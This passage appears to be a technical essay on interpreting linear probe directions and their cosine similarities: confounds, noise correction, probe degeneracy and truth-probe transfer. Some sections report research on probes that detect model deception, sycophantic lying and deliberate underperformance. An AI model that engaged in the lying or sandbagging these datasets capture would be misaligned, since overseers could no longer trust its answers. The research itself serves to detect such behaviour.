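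In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) studied image classifiers using CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled for 40 attributes. They computed a direction for each attribute by a method equivalent to a difference of means. The cosines between directions resembled the correlations between labels. "Smiling", "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open" had very similar directions, and so did "beard" and "necktie", which occur together in pictures of men. *ICON decomposition* (2026) points out that when a method examines one concept at a time, a concept the network never uses can appear important because it correlates with one the network does use.

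Erogullari and colleagues reduced the overlap with a penalty that pushes the directions apart until they are nearly perpendicular. The separated directions still detected their attributes almost as well. Separating the directions is useful for editing images, but it can't show whether the original similarity was real, because the penalty would also separate directions that are related within the network.

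The best remedy is to choose equal numbers of examples for all four combinations of labels, which makes r zero. If that is impossible, researchers can fit all the labels at once. *ConceptBasis* (2026) does this with a joint regression that estimates each concept's effect while holding the others constant. In the example above, joint regression would recover a and b exactly if the activations had no noise. With noise, it overcorrects because the errors in the two estimates have a correlation of −r. Directions fitted to pure noise would therefore have a cosine of about −0.6 instead of 0.6.

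### Templates, text length and answer words

Two tasks can have separate examples and still share a format. To measure how much format matters for probes that detect whether a model is being tested, Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six ways to present a prompt as a test and six ways to present it as ordinary use. Noël paired each test format with each ordinary-use format and placed the same task texts inside all 36 pairs. Across ten models, two directions from the same pair of formats but different task texts had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had a cosine of 0.37, even though they were supposed to measure the same concept.

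More task texts would not have closed this gap, because a single text already recovered the direction for a given combination almost perfectly. The directions for two different concepts in one template could therefore easily be more similar than the directions for one concept in two templates.

Even an irrelevant prompt template changes the truth direction. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compared truth directions from bare statements with directions from statements inside control prompts that did not ask the model to judge truth. The cosine similarities between them were low in most layers, though an instruction to judge truth changed the directions more.

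The positive and negative examples in a dataset can also differ in simple properties of their text. Noël trained a classifier using only the words in each prompt. It separated test prompts from ordinary requests with an AUROC of 0.993, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It was equally good at separating harmful from harmless instructions in a dataset that researchers often use to find refusal directions, where text length alone gave 0.80. If the positive examples in two tasks are both longer than the negative ones, both probes can pick up length. To check for shared surface features, researchers can train a word-based classifier on one task and test it on the other. If it succeeds, the tasks share features that could also make the probe directions similar.

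Answer words cause a similar problem when a probe reads the last token before the model responds, because the activation already contains information about the coming word. Let w be the difference in activation between preparing to answer "yes" and "no". If "yes" is the positive answer in both tasks, the directions are a + w and b + w, and the cosine is again 1/2 when a, b and w are perpendicular and equal in length. If "yes" is positive in one task and "no" in the other, the cosine is −1/2, which could hide a real similarity. Rephrasing half of the questions, for example by asking whether a statement is false, makes w cancel within each task.

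Researchers can reverse a known confound in the training data. In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) tested whether probes for grammaticality were actually detecting how probable a sentence is. They trained probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that relied on probability should then have failed on ordinary sentences, but average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points in any of the 25 models.

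They also tried subtracting the confound from the direction itself. They computed directions for properties such as plausibility and truth from separate datasets, then removed the part of each grammaticality direction that lay along those directions. The probes still worked about as well. As a check on the method, they removed the average of other grammaticality directions, and the probes stopped working.

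The same subtraction can be applied to a cosine. Let c be the cosine between two probe directions, and let c_A and c_B be their cosines with a confound direction. After removing the confound from both, the cosine is:

(c − c_A c_B) / √((1 − c_A²)(1 − c_B²))

If c is 0.6 and both directions have a cosine of 0.7 with text length, the remaining cosine is 0.22.

Removing a confound direction only works if that direction comes from other data. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* computed the main direction that four emotions shared in Moshi, a model that listens and speaks at the same time, and removed it from all four. The cosine between the angry and happy directions fell from 0.69 to −0.56, and adding the angry direction no longer made the model sound angry. The shared direction had contained part of what the study was meant to measure.

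### Shared speakers

The same study measured the effect of one confound, the speakers' voices. Its recordings came from ten people, who each spoke in every emotion and in a neutral tone. The study first computed each emotion's direction from all ten speakers, then recomputed the directions from separate groups of five, so that the two directions in each comparison shared no speakers. The cosines between different emotions fell, and from this drop the study estimated that shared speakers account for about a third of the similarity.

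The voices may contribute less than this comparison suggests. Each direction is computed by subtracting neutral recordings, and splitting the speakers also split those recordings, so the comparison removed errors from the shared neutral set as well. Averages over five people are also less precise than averages over ten, and that alone lowers the cosine.

The directions for anger, happiness and surprise remained similar even without shared speakers. The cosine with the surprise direction was 0.60 for anger and 0.59 for happiness. The neutral recordings could still contribute to this similarity, because a flat tone provides a similar contrast whoever is speaking. But they can't fully explain it, because the sad direction used the same kind of contrast and was much less similar to the others.

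### Split-half comparison and correction for noise

Whether 0.60 is high depends on how similar two estimates of the same task's direction are. The usual check is to split the task's examples into two halves, compute a direction from each, and take the cosine between them.

Write each estimated direction as a true direction plus an error, such as a + e_A, where errors are independent and roughly perpendicular to everything else. The split-half cosine for task A is then about:

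R_A = ‖a‖² / (‖a‖² + ‖e_A‖²)

Errors also lower the cosine between tasks, by a factor of √(R_A R_B). Dividing by this factor gives an estimate of the cosine without noise:

corrected cosine = observed cosine / √(R_A R_B)

If the observed cosine is 0.45 and both split-half cosines are 0.5, the corrected cosine is 0.45/0.5 = 0.9. The two directions are nearly parallel, and noise accounts for most of the apparent difference. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, describes this correction as the vector form of one that Charles Spearman introduced for correlations in 1904.

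The split-half value and the cosine it corrects must be based on the same number of examples. If the 0.45 came from all the data, its errors were smaller than those of the halves. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) uses the Spearman–Brown formula, 2R/(1 + R), to convert a split-half value into one for the full sample. This raises 0.5 to 0.67, which lowers the corrected cosine from 0.9 to 0.68.

Varshney also gives a formula for predicting the split-half cosine of a difference of means. With n examples per class in d dimensions, it is about:

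1 / (1 + 4/κ), where κ = nρ²/d

Here ρ is the distance between the class means divided by the standard deviation of the activations in a typical dimension. For harmful and harmless prompts in Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 256 examples of each, the measured split-half cosines were 0.978 to 0.994, so these directions need almost no correction. The formula was accurate to within 0.001. If the distance between the classes were a tenth of a standard deviation per dimension (ρ/√d = 0.1), the same number of examples would give a split-half cosine of 0.39.

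A small difference between directions can also be meaningful if the directions are estimated precisely. Varshney compared the refusal direction in the original model with the direction in a copy whose weights had been compressed to 4 bits, and the cosine was 0.965. Directions estimated from split halves of the data within the compressed model had a cosine of 0.980, with a standard deviation of 0.005. Compression had therefore changed the direction by more than noise could explain, even though most researchers would call a cosine of 0.965 a match.

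The correction assumes that the errors in the two tasks are independent. Shared neutral examples or correlated labels break this assumption and raise the observed cosine, and dividing by the split-half values then inflates it further, sometimes to more than 1. Researchers can avoid this by computing the directions for tasks A and B from separate sets of examples. When the split-half cosines are close to zero, small errors in them change the corrected cosine a lot, so it is safer to report the raw cosine beside the highest value that noise allows, as *Pixels over Symbols* (2026) does for correlations between model and human behaviour. Correction also doesn't make a result more significant, because it enlarges the chance baseline by the same factor.

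How researchers split the data determines what counts as noise. In Noël's experiment, random halves with the same template agreed almost perfectly, so correcting for noise would have changed almost nothing. Halves with different templates had a cosine of 0.37, which is the relevant limit for claims about the concept rather than its wording. In the speech study, halves with different speakers had a cosine of 0.65 for angry and 0.60 for happy. If the value for surprise lies between these two, the corrected cosines of surprise with angry and happy are between 0.92 and 0.98, so even without shared speakers, the similarity was almost as high as these recordings allow.

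The moral-foundations study offers a harder test because it also measured the same concepts with materials written by other researchers. It computed directions in OLMo-2 7B from a published set of short moral scenarios, five per category. Directions for different categories within this set had mean cosines of 0.42 to 0.62, depending on the layer. Directions for the same category from the two datasets had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.21. Five scenarios give a noisy estimate, which lowers the cosines between datasets. The study also attributes the high cosines between categories to the small sample, but independent errors would lower those too. A more likely cause is the neutral baseline that all six categories shared in this test.

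### Which control answers which confound

| What the tasks share | Control | What can still raise the cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral examples | A matched neutral twin for every positive example | Other properties of the positive examples, such as emotional tone |
| An unknown effect of the method | Control concepts with the same design and type of probe | Properties that the control concepts lack |
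| Examples with correlated labels | Equal numbers of every label combination, or paired shuffling for the effect of noise | Correlations with a property that nobody labelled |
| Template | Several templates per task, with none in common | Wording that all the templates have in common |
| Speakers or authors | Separate people for each task | Habits common to most people |
| Text length or sentence probability | Matching, or training on examples that reverse the association | Confounds that nobody thought to measure |
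| Answer words | Swapping the positive answer in half of the questions | Other features of the expected response, such as its length |

Split-half correction can supplement these controls but not replace any of them, because it adjusts for errors that differ between halves and leaves in everything the halves share.

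## Does the data determine a single probe direction?

Many directions often separate the same examples about equally well, which is called probe degeneracy. The training method determines which of these directions a researcher gets. Even with unlimited data, the best classifier and the difference of means can point in very different directions, so the cosine between two tasks' probe directions depends on which of them a study computes.

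### Fewer examples than dimensions

If a dataset has one positive example at (1, 0) and one negative example at (−1, 0), a probe without an offset separates them whenever its first weight is positive. The directions (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1) therefore both have perfect accuracy, although the cosine between them is −0.98.

The residual stream leaves far more freedom. Let w be a trained probe, and let u be a direction along which the training examples do not differ, so that u·h is the same for all of them. Then:

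(w + βu)·h = w·h + constant

If a probe scores an activation x as w·x + b, and u·x is the same for every training example, then replacing w with w + βu shifts every training score by the same constant. Changing b can cancel that shift, so both directions can give every training example the same score. If w and u are perpendicular unit vectors, the cosine between w and w + βu is 1/√(1 + β²), which falls towards zero as β grows.

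The n examples in d dimensions differ along at most n − 1 directions, which leaves at least d − n + 1 directions like u. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* trained each probe on 64 examples in 2,048 dimensions, so at least 1,985 directions had no effect on the training scores.

With so few examples, perfect training accuracy isn't evidence of a signal either. Unless the examples are arranged in some special way, some direction will separate them under any labelling, even a random one. Held-out examples are a better test, but they constrain a probe only along the directions in which they vary.

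Stable accuracy therefore doesn't imply a stable direction. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct, using three random seeds to split the data. The standard deviation of the probes' AUROC was below 0.02 in 10 of 11 models, but it rose to about 0.20 in two models when the probes were tested on other datasets. The paper suggests a mismatch between those models and datasets as the cause, but probes that agree on the dataset they were trained on but differ on others would produce the same result.

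### How training chooses a direction

Gradient descent trains a logistic-regression probe in small steps. With labels yᵢ of 0 or 1, predicted probabilities pᵢ and step size η, each step adds this to the weights:

η · [(y₁ − p₁)h₁ + (y₂ − p₂)h₂ + … + (yₙ − pₙ)hₙ]

Each gradient step adds a weighted sum of training activations to the probe's weights, so it cannot change the weights along a direction perpendicular to all of those activations. Along that direction, the weights keep their initial value, which is zero if they start at zero and depends on the random seed if they start at random values.

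Two probes trained with the same seed can therefore be similar because both keep the same leftover vector. This vector raises their cosine similarity, just as a shared neutral mean does, but it comes entirely from the random number generator.

An L2 penalty prevents this by adding a multiple of the squared length of w to the training loss. The leftover vector makes w longer without improving any training score, so the penalty shrinks it to zero. As in ridge regression, a strong penalty also moves the probe towards the difference of means.

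Without a penalty, the weights grow indefinitely if the classes are separable. Their direction slowly approaches the one with the widest margin between the classes, which depends mainly on the examples closest to the boundary. Most researchers stop training long before that point, so the probe's direction also depends on the number of steps. The optimiser affects the direction too. Adam, a popular one, rescales the step for each coordinate separately, so it can move the weights in directions that ordinary gradient descent cannot.

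The moral-foundations study shows how much random numbers can affect the cosine between probe directions. It tracked the mean cosine between its moral directions at 37 points during the language model's training. In an early run without fixed seeds, the cosine jumped between about 0.28 and 0.38, with spikes at every 5,000th training step. These jumps were larger than the entire variation between layers in the finished model, which was 0.06, and they disappeared when the study fixed the seed.

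The probe direction also depends on the units of the activations. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022), a study of concept directions in image classifiers, proves that multiplying one axis by γ multiplies the difference of means along that axis by γ but divides the weight from unpenalised logistic regression by γ. If both directions start as (1, 1), multiplying the first axis by 10 changes the difference of means to (10, 1) and the weights to (0.1, 1), so the cosine between them falls from 1 to 0.20. Many researchers rescale every axis to unit variance before training, so they need to convert the weights back to common units before comparing them.

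### What bootstrap checks can show

Researchers often use a bootstrap to find out how much a direction depends on the particular examples in the dataset. They draw examples at random with replacement, so some appear several times and about 37% not at all. They then retrain the probe and compute the cosine between the new direction and the original one.

The moral-foundations study did this 200 times for each category and layer, and called a direction stable if the mean cosine was above 0.8. In OLMo-2 1B, the cosines were mostly between 0.74 and 0.80 in the first six layers and above 0.80 in the other ten. In OLMo-2 7B, 110 of 192 directions exceeded this threshold.

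These figures are less reassuring than they look, because the original and resampled directions have most of their examples in common. For a difference of means, write the original direction as a + e, a signal plus an error. A bootstrap direction is then roughly a + e + e′, where the new error e′ is about as long as e. Let R be the expected cosine between directions from two independent datasets of the same size, which is what a split-half comparison estimates for half the data. Then:

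bootstrap cosine ≈ 1/√(2 − R)

| Bootstrap cosine | Expected cosine between independent datasets |
|---|---|
| 0.71 | 0 |
| 0.74 | 0.17 |
| 0.80 | 0.44 |
| 0.85 | 0.62 |
| 0.95 | 0.89 |

A direction fitted to pure noise therefore has a bootstrap cosine of about 0.71. For trained probes, the formula is only a guide, and the noise value can be even higher. Duplicates don't affect a maximum-margin probe, so if the examples are nearly perpendicular to one another, its cosine for pure noise is the square root of the share of examples drawn at least once, √0.63, or about 0.80.

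The moral probes classified held-out sentences well, so they had found a signal, but passing a threshold of 0.8 doesn't show how much of each direction comes from that signal. The study lowered the threshold to 0.7 for a second set of probes, trained on moral dilemmas. Of 240 directions, 239 passed, but directions fitted to noise would also pass.

Probes with a strong penalty can be much more consistent. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained 30 truth probes on models fine-tuned to play personas such as Charles Darwin. Each had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the probe for the original model. But all the probes used the same four sets of statements, so any error from the choice of statements would be much the same in each. The result shows that fine-tuning hardly changed the direction, but other statements could still give a different one.

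### Different probes for the same behaviour

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* and the moral-foundations study both compared types of probe on identical data, so differences between datasets can't explain differences between the probes.

| Concept and model | Directions compared | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Compassion, Llama | Logistic regression and difference of means | 0.99 |
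| Compassion, Qwen | Logistic regression and difference of means | 0.98 |
| Honesty, Llama | Logistic regression and difference of means | 0.94 |
| Honesty, Qwen | Logistic regression and difference of means | 0.80 |
| Moral categories, OLMo-2 1B | Logistic regression and difference of means | 0.67 to 0.72 |
| Moral categories, OLMo-2 1B | Logistic regression and main axis of the pair differences | 0.07 to 0.26 (absolute value) |

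The steering paper attributes the lower value for honesty in Qwen to greater overlap between the classes. When classes overlap, a logistic regression probe can be more accurate if its direction differs from that of the line between the class means.

The last row uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the axis along which data vary most. The study took the difference between the moral and neutral sentence in each pair and computed the main axis of these differences. It attributes the poor result to having only 32 pairs per category. PCA also normally subtracts the mean first. The mean of these differences is the difference of means, so subtracting it would have removed the concept before the axis was computed.

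Theory gives only a weak guarantee that different types of probe will find similar directions. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) proves that the cosine between the difference of means and the Fisher direction is at least 1/κ, where κ is the largest within-class variance along any axis divided by the smallest. The best possible bound is 2√κ/(1 + κ), which is 0.8 when κ is 4 but only 0.02 when κ is 10,000.

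The logistic regression and Fisher directions are usually closer to each other than to the difference of means. In *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) compared probes using a cosine that weights each axis by how much the data vary along it. They found the logistic regression and Fisher directions almost interchangeable as reference directions, while using the difference of means as the reference gave clearly different results.

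Probes that detect a behaviour equally well can have very different effects when used for steering. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained several kinds of probe for deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Three perfectly separated held-out examples of the kind they were trained on. Bajwa and Poesio then computed the same three kinds of direction at five neighbouring layers, added them to the activations for honest transcripts, and measured how much more likely the model was to judge the assistant deceptive. On their scale, 1 is the normal gap between honest and deceptive transcripts.

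When every direction was scaled to twice the distance between the classes, the effect was 1.53 for the difference of means, 0.56 for a probe that learns which tokens to weight, and 0.13 for logistic regression. On a separate set of lies, the difference of means moved the judgement by 0.05 in the expected way, while logistic regression moved it by 0.09 in the opposite way. These last two effects are small, but the first three show that perfect detection does not determine a single direction.

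### Weights and patterns

More data would remove the ambiguity that arises when several directions fit a small set of examples. It would not make a classifier's weights match the difference of means, because the weights are chosen to separate the classes, while the difference of means measures how the classes' average activations differ. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explain this for brain recordings with many measurement channels in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. The same mathematics applies to the dimensions of a residual stream.

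A pattern describes how strongly a signal appears in each channel. For two classes, it is the difference between the class means. A filter is a set of weights that extracts the signal from the channels. It has to pick up the signal and cancel everything else, so it may give a large weight to a channel that doesn't contain the signal.

In their two-channel example, the class means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so only the first channel contains the signal. The noise has variance 1.02 in the first channel and 0.15 in the second, with a covariance of −0.30 between them. The Fisher direction is proportional to (1, 2), which gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. Because the noise in the two channels tends to have opposite signs, adding the second channel cancels much of the noise in the first. The correlation with the class label rises from 0.83 for the first channel alone to 0.92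 for the weighted sum. The cosine between the Fisher direction (the filter) and the direction of the signal (the pattern) is only 0.45.

Haufe and colleagues also show how to convert a filter into a pattern:

pattern ∝ Σₓw

Here Σₓ is the covariance of the activations pooled across both classes. Multiplying an exact Fisher direction by Σₓ gives back the difference of means. For any other probe, the product is the covariance between each dimension and the probe's score, so it describes whatever the probe has picked up.

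Simulations based on electrical recordings from the brain's surface suggest that most channels without a signal don't receive large weights. But the distinction between weights and patterns also matters in artificial networks. Pahde and colleagues inserted known features into images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin, and measured how the activations for each image changed. In every convolutional layer of the image classifier VGG16, the difference of means was closer to this change than a trained classifier's weights were, although the weights separated the classes better. The comparison favours patterns, since the change in activations is itself a difference between images with and without the feature. It confirms that weights are a poor estimate of how a feature changes the activations, but they may still be the best way to detect the feature.

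### Two probes that subtract the same noise

Because filters cancel noise, two unrelated tasks can have similar probe directions. Suppose three coordinates of the residual stream are:

x₁ = z_A + e

x₂ = z_B + e

x₃ = e

The labels z_A and z_B for tasks A and B are independent, and each is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The disturbance e, which might reflect the topic of the text, has variance 1 and is unrelated to either label. Each coordinate also has a little independent noise.

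The difference of means is (2, 0, 0) for task A and (0, 2, 0) for task B, so the patterns are perpendicular. The best way to recover z_A, however, is to subtract x₃ from x₁, which cancels e. As the independent noise shrinks, the Fisher directions therefore approach:

w_A = (1, 0, −1)

w_B = (0, 1, −1)

cos(w_A, w_B) = 1 / (√2 · √2) = 1/2

The cosine is already 0.48 when the independent noise has a variance of 0.01.

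The components that write z_A may be unrelated to those that write z_B. The probes are similar only because they subtract the same noise. More data would not change this, and neither would pairing each positive example with a matched neutral example, because e would still vary within each class.

The choice of data can even reverse the sign of the cosine when the model stays the same. If researchers hold z_B constant while collecting data for task A, then x₂ becomes a second copy of e, and the best probe subtracts the average of x₂ and x₃ from x₁, so its direction is (1, −1/2, −1/2). If they also hold z_A constant for task B, the best probe for that task has direction (−1/2, 1, −1/2), and the cosine between the two directions is −1/2.

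Researchers can detect this problem by converting both probes into patterns. In the original example, multiplying each Fisher direction by the activation covariance gives the patterns (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which have a cosine similarity of zero.

The reverse can also happen. Suppose task A has the original data from the two-channel example, and task B has the same class means but a noise covariance of +0.30 instead of −0.30. The differences of means are identical, so their cosine is 1. The Fisher directions are (1, 2) for task A and (1, −2) for task B, with a cosine of −0.6. So even if the same components wrote the same signal in both tasks, the trained probes would point in largely opposite directions because the noise differs.

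### Removing a direction and training again

One way to look for further directions is iterative nullspace projection, which Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020 to remove protected attributes from a model's representations. It has four steps:

1. Train a probe and scale its direction w to length one.
2. Remove the part of every activation along that direction: h′ = h − (h·w)w.
3. Train a new probe on the remaining activations.
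4. Repeat until new probes do no better than guessing on held-out examples.

Each new direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones, but five working probes from five rounds don't show that the model represents the concept in five separate ways. In the two-channel example, the data contain only one signal, yet two perpendicular directions both decode the concept. If the noise is Gaussian, the first probe, along (1, 2), is 99% accurate. After its direction is removed, the class means are still 2.68 apart, compared with 3 at the start, and a second probe, along (2, −1), is 90% accurate.

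Removing the first probe's direction leaves much of the class information in place because the probe points along the filter, not the pattern, which is the difference between the class means. If researchers remove the difference-of-means direction instead, the two means coincide after one round, and logistic regression can then do no better than a constant prediction on the examples used to compute the means. The number of working directions therefore depends partly on the removal method.

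Several directions may also work because different components write the same information along different directions, or because the label correlates with several properties, such as topic and length, that each have their own direction. A direction that performs well on varied new data is less likely to reflect an accidental correlate, and researchers have found perpendicular truth directions that generalise to such data.

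A cosine compares only one direction from each task. Two tasks could share every working direction and still have perpendicular probes if training happened to produce a different direction for each. Researchers can avoid this problem by running several rounds of probing for each task and comparing the subspaces that the resulting directions span, using principal angles and a suitable chance baseline.

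### Can very different steering vectors have the same effect?

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that testing which direction changes a model's behaviour cannot identify a single direction, because infinitely many steering vectors have the same effect.

Their argument concerns the model's logits, the scores it gives to each possible next token. For a small steering strength α, adding αv to the activations changes the logits by about αJv. The Jacobian J is a matrix that describes how each logit responds to a small change along each dimension of the stream. The null space of J contains every vector v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0. For any such vector:

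J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

So v and v + v₀ have the same effect on the output, to a first approximation. If v₀ is perpendicular to v and equally long, the cosine between v and v + v₀ is 0.71, and it falls as v₀ gets longer.

The algebra is correct, but it requires J to have a null space. J has a row for each token in the vocabulary, far more than the number of dimensions, so it may not have a null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath infer a large one from the low rank of the activations, which varied noticeably along only 57 to 63 of 4,096 directions in Llama-3.1-8B and 116 to 139 of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B. But they used 200 prompts, and activations from 200 prompts cannot vary around their mean along more than 199 directions. Moving the activations along a direction in which they don't normally vary could also change the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they don't verify that these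 directions are the ones in J's null space.

In the main experiment, Venkatesh and Kurapath computed two steering vectors for each of five traits, such as formality and sentiment. One was the difference of mean activations from 50 pairs of prompts, and the other was the first principal component of the same activations. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to +0.32. Automatic classifiers then scored how strongly the generated texts showed each trait. The average scores for the two vectors always differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations, and Venkatesh and Kurapath concluded that the vectors have equivalent effects.

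Similar scores are weak evidence that two vectors are equivalent unless steering changed the scores. If neither vector had much effect, any two vectors would seem equivalent. The paper states that steering reliably shifts behaviour in the intended direction, but it plots the trait scores without giving an effect size relative to unsteered text. The sentiment result in Llama also raises doubt, because two vectors with a cosine of −0.54 gave scores only 0.19 standard deviations apart. If one had made the text much more positive, the other would normally have made it less positive, since it points partly the opposite way. A large null space could explain this result if the vectors agreed in the few directions that affect the scores and strongly opposed each other elsewhere, but a weak effect from both vectors is a simpler explanation.

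Steering did change the model's output logits, but the logit results don't support the null-space explanation well. If most of the space were null, adding a random perpendicular vector with the same length as v to a steered model should have had almost no effect. Instead, it moved the logits 85 to 105% as far as steering itself had in Qwen, and 54 to 84% as far in Llama.

Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that in Qwen, adding the perpendicular vector changed the logits only 0.67 to 0.73 times as much as replacing v with a random vector of the same length. Geometry alone would produce about this ratio, even without a null space. If v has length L, adding the perpendicular vector moves the activations by L, while replacing v with a random vector moves them by about √2·L, so the expected ratio is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The ratios for Llama were 0.47 to 0.68, which is somewhat better evidence that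 Llama is less sensitive to random directions than to v.

Some of the behavioural results also exceed the paper's limit for equivalence, 0.2 standard deviations. Random perpendicular vectors changed sentiment scores by 0.27 to 0.29 on average, and the differences for truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7 in a test on several kinds of prompt. The paper attributes these larger differences to greater variance in the classifiers' scores, but dividing by a larger standard deviation should make them smaller.

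The experiments therefore don't establish how much real steering vectors can vary without changing their effect on the output. The algebra still matters for cosine similarity, because a component that doesn't affect the output counts as much in a cosine as one that does. Two steering vectors that share a large component with no effect on the output would have a high cosine, even if the parts that change the output were perpendicular.

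## What does similarity predict about how a probe transfers to another task?

Ordinary cosine similarity between probe directions predicts transfer only roughly, because it includes components along which the data barely vary, and these hardly affect the probe's scores. A version that accounts for how the new task's data vary predicts transfer almost perfectly. Most of the evidence comes from a dispute about whether language models have one truth direction or many.

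### One truth direction or many?

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that truth directions transfer between topics and sentence structures. *Language Models Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2025) found instead that probes for a model's errors generalise only between tasks that require similar skills.

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* makes a detailed case that probe directions differ between tasks. Its probes predicted whether Qwen 2.5 7B had answered a question correctly, on seven question sets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. Probes transferred among three general-knowledge sets but mostly failed to transfer between other sets. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. The most similar pair had a cosine above 0.7 and transferred well. Across all pairs, the correlation between cosine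 and transfer was 0.59, so cosine accounted for about 35% of the variation in transfer. A probe trained on six of the sets still did worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself.

The paper describes cosines below 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, although a cosine of 0.5 means an angle of 60 degrees. It also reports that sparse probes, trained with a penalty that sets most weights to exactly zero, used almost entirely different coordinates for different tasks. This is weaker evidence of different signals than it seems, because the penalty tends to keep only one of two coordinates that carry nearly the same information. Two sparse probes can therefore read the same signal from different coordinates.

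A low cosine doesn't always prevent transfer, either. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, computed difference-of-means directions for correct answers on three benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU (academic subjects) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). In two of three small models, every pair of directions had a cosine below 0.15 in absolute value. They use this to explain why the ARC direction failed on TruthfulQA. But the ARC direction worked on related MMLU subjects, where it chose answers 6 to 20 percentage points more accurately than the model's own probabilities did. Near-orthogonality can't explain the failure if it also holds for a pair that transfers. (The authors have since given the paper a more cautious title, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*.)

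Transfer also depends on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* trained probes on simple statements about cities and tested them on negated versions. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was close to 0, which means the probes ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both kinds of statement. Two studies of the same model could therefore reach opposite conclusions about transfer if one used an early layer and the other a middle layer.

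### The truthfulness-spectrum study

Ying and colleagues argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that both sides can be right, because a model can have general and specific truth directions at the same time. Their main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B and three groups of data:

- True and false statements of five types: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical.
- Two new tests of lying. For sycophantic lying, they first recorded the model's answer to a science question, then asked again with a message from a supposed expert who preferred a different answer. A switch to the expert's answer counted as a lie. For expectation-inverted lying, the prompt asked the model to play a dishonest person, so true statements counted as lies.
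- Three existing tests of deception, involving insider trading, role-play and deliberate underperformance.

Probes for each of the five truth types worked well on the other four, but their AUROC was only about 0.55 on both new tests of lying. A probe for expectation-inverted lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the ordinary statements, which is worse than guessing. Yet a probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each as the best individual probe.

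Ying and colleagues conclude that poor transfer doesn't rule out a general direction, because training on one domain may simply fail to find it. Suppose true and false statements in domain A differ by 2 along a general direction g and by 2 along a direction a specific to that domain. Domain B has the same g and its own direction b. The noise is Gaussian, with variance 1 along g and 0.1 along a and b in both domains. The Fisher directions, written in the order (g, a, b), are then:

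w_A = (1, 10, 0)

w_B = (1, 0, 10)

The probes for A and B have a cosine of 1/101 (about 0.01), and the probe for A has an AUROC of only 0.67 on B. A probe along g alone would have an AUROC of 0.92 in both domains, but training on either domain favours the specific direction because it is less noisy.

Probes can have similar directions and transfer well even if the encoding is not entirely general. Ying and colleagues erased all the information that a linear probe could use to recognise one truth type, then retrained probes on the others. Each new probe was still perfect on its own type but transferred to only some of the others. The original probes had transferred well between all five types, so their transfer did not reveal the directions that only some of the types share.

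They also used iterative nullspace projection to extract five mutually perpendicular directions that classified statements accurately across all the domains. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading. Any two of these directions have a cosine of zero, even though both separate truth from falsehood in the same domains.

The jointly trained probe is weaker evidence for a general truth representation than it appears. Suppose true and false statements lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) in one domain, and at (0, 1) and (0, −1) in another. The separate probes are perpendicular, but a joint probe along (1, 1) classifies both domains perfectly by adding two unrelated signals. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general directions may be combinations of specific ones. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* similarly found that a probe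 trained on all seven sets performed about as well as the sum of the seven separate probes. A domain left out of training is a better test of generality, and the combined probes in that paper did poorly on such domains.

Another difference is that the spectrum study took most of its statements from a prepared list, while the earlier paper labelled the model's own answers. A model can answer wrongly because it lacks the relevant knowledge, and its activations may then contain nothing that marks the answer as false.

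Within one study, similarity can depend on how researchers train the probes. Ying and colleagues found that in Llama models, probes for ordinary truth detected sycophantic lying worse after post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant. In the 70B model, AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.62, and the probe directions also became less similar. In two Qwen models, similarity dropped only when the researchers made the penalty on the probe weights 10,000 times stronger.

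### The Mahalanobis cosine

To explain which probes transfer, Ying and colleagues used a cosine that takes account of the data. For probe weights u and v, the Mahalanobis cosine is:

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv)

Here Σ is the covariance of the test task's activations, computed over both classes together. If the activations have equal variance on every axis and no correlations, this is the ordinary cosine.

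The Mahalanobis cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. A probe with weights u gives activation x the score u·x + b. Across the test data, this score has variance uᵀΣu, and its covariance with the score from a probe with weights v is uᵀΣv. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the Mahalanobis cosine. This holds for any distribution, and the offsets don't matter because they shift all of a probe's scores equally.

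For example, suppose the test data have variance 100 on the first axis and 1 on the second, with no correlation between the axes.

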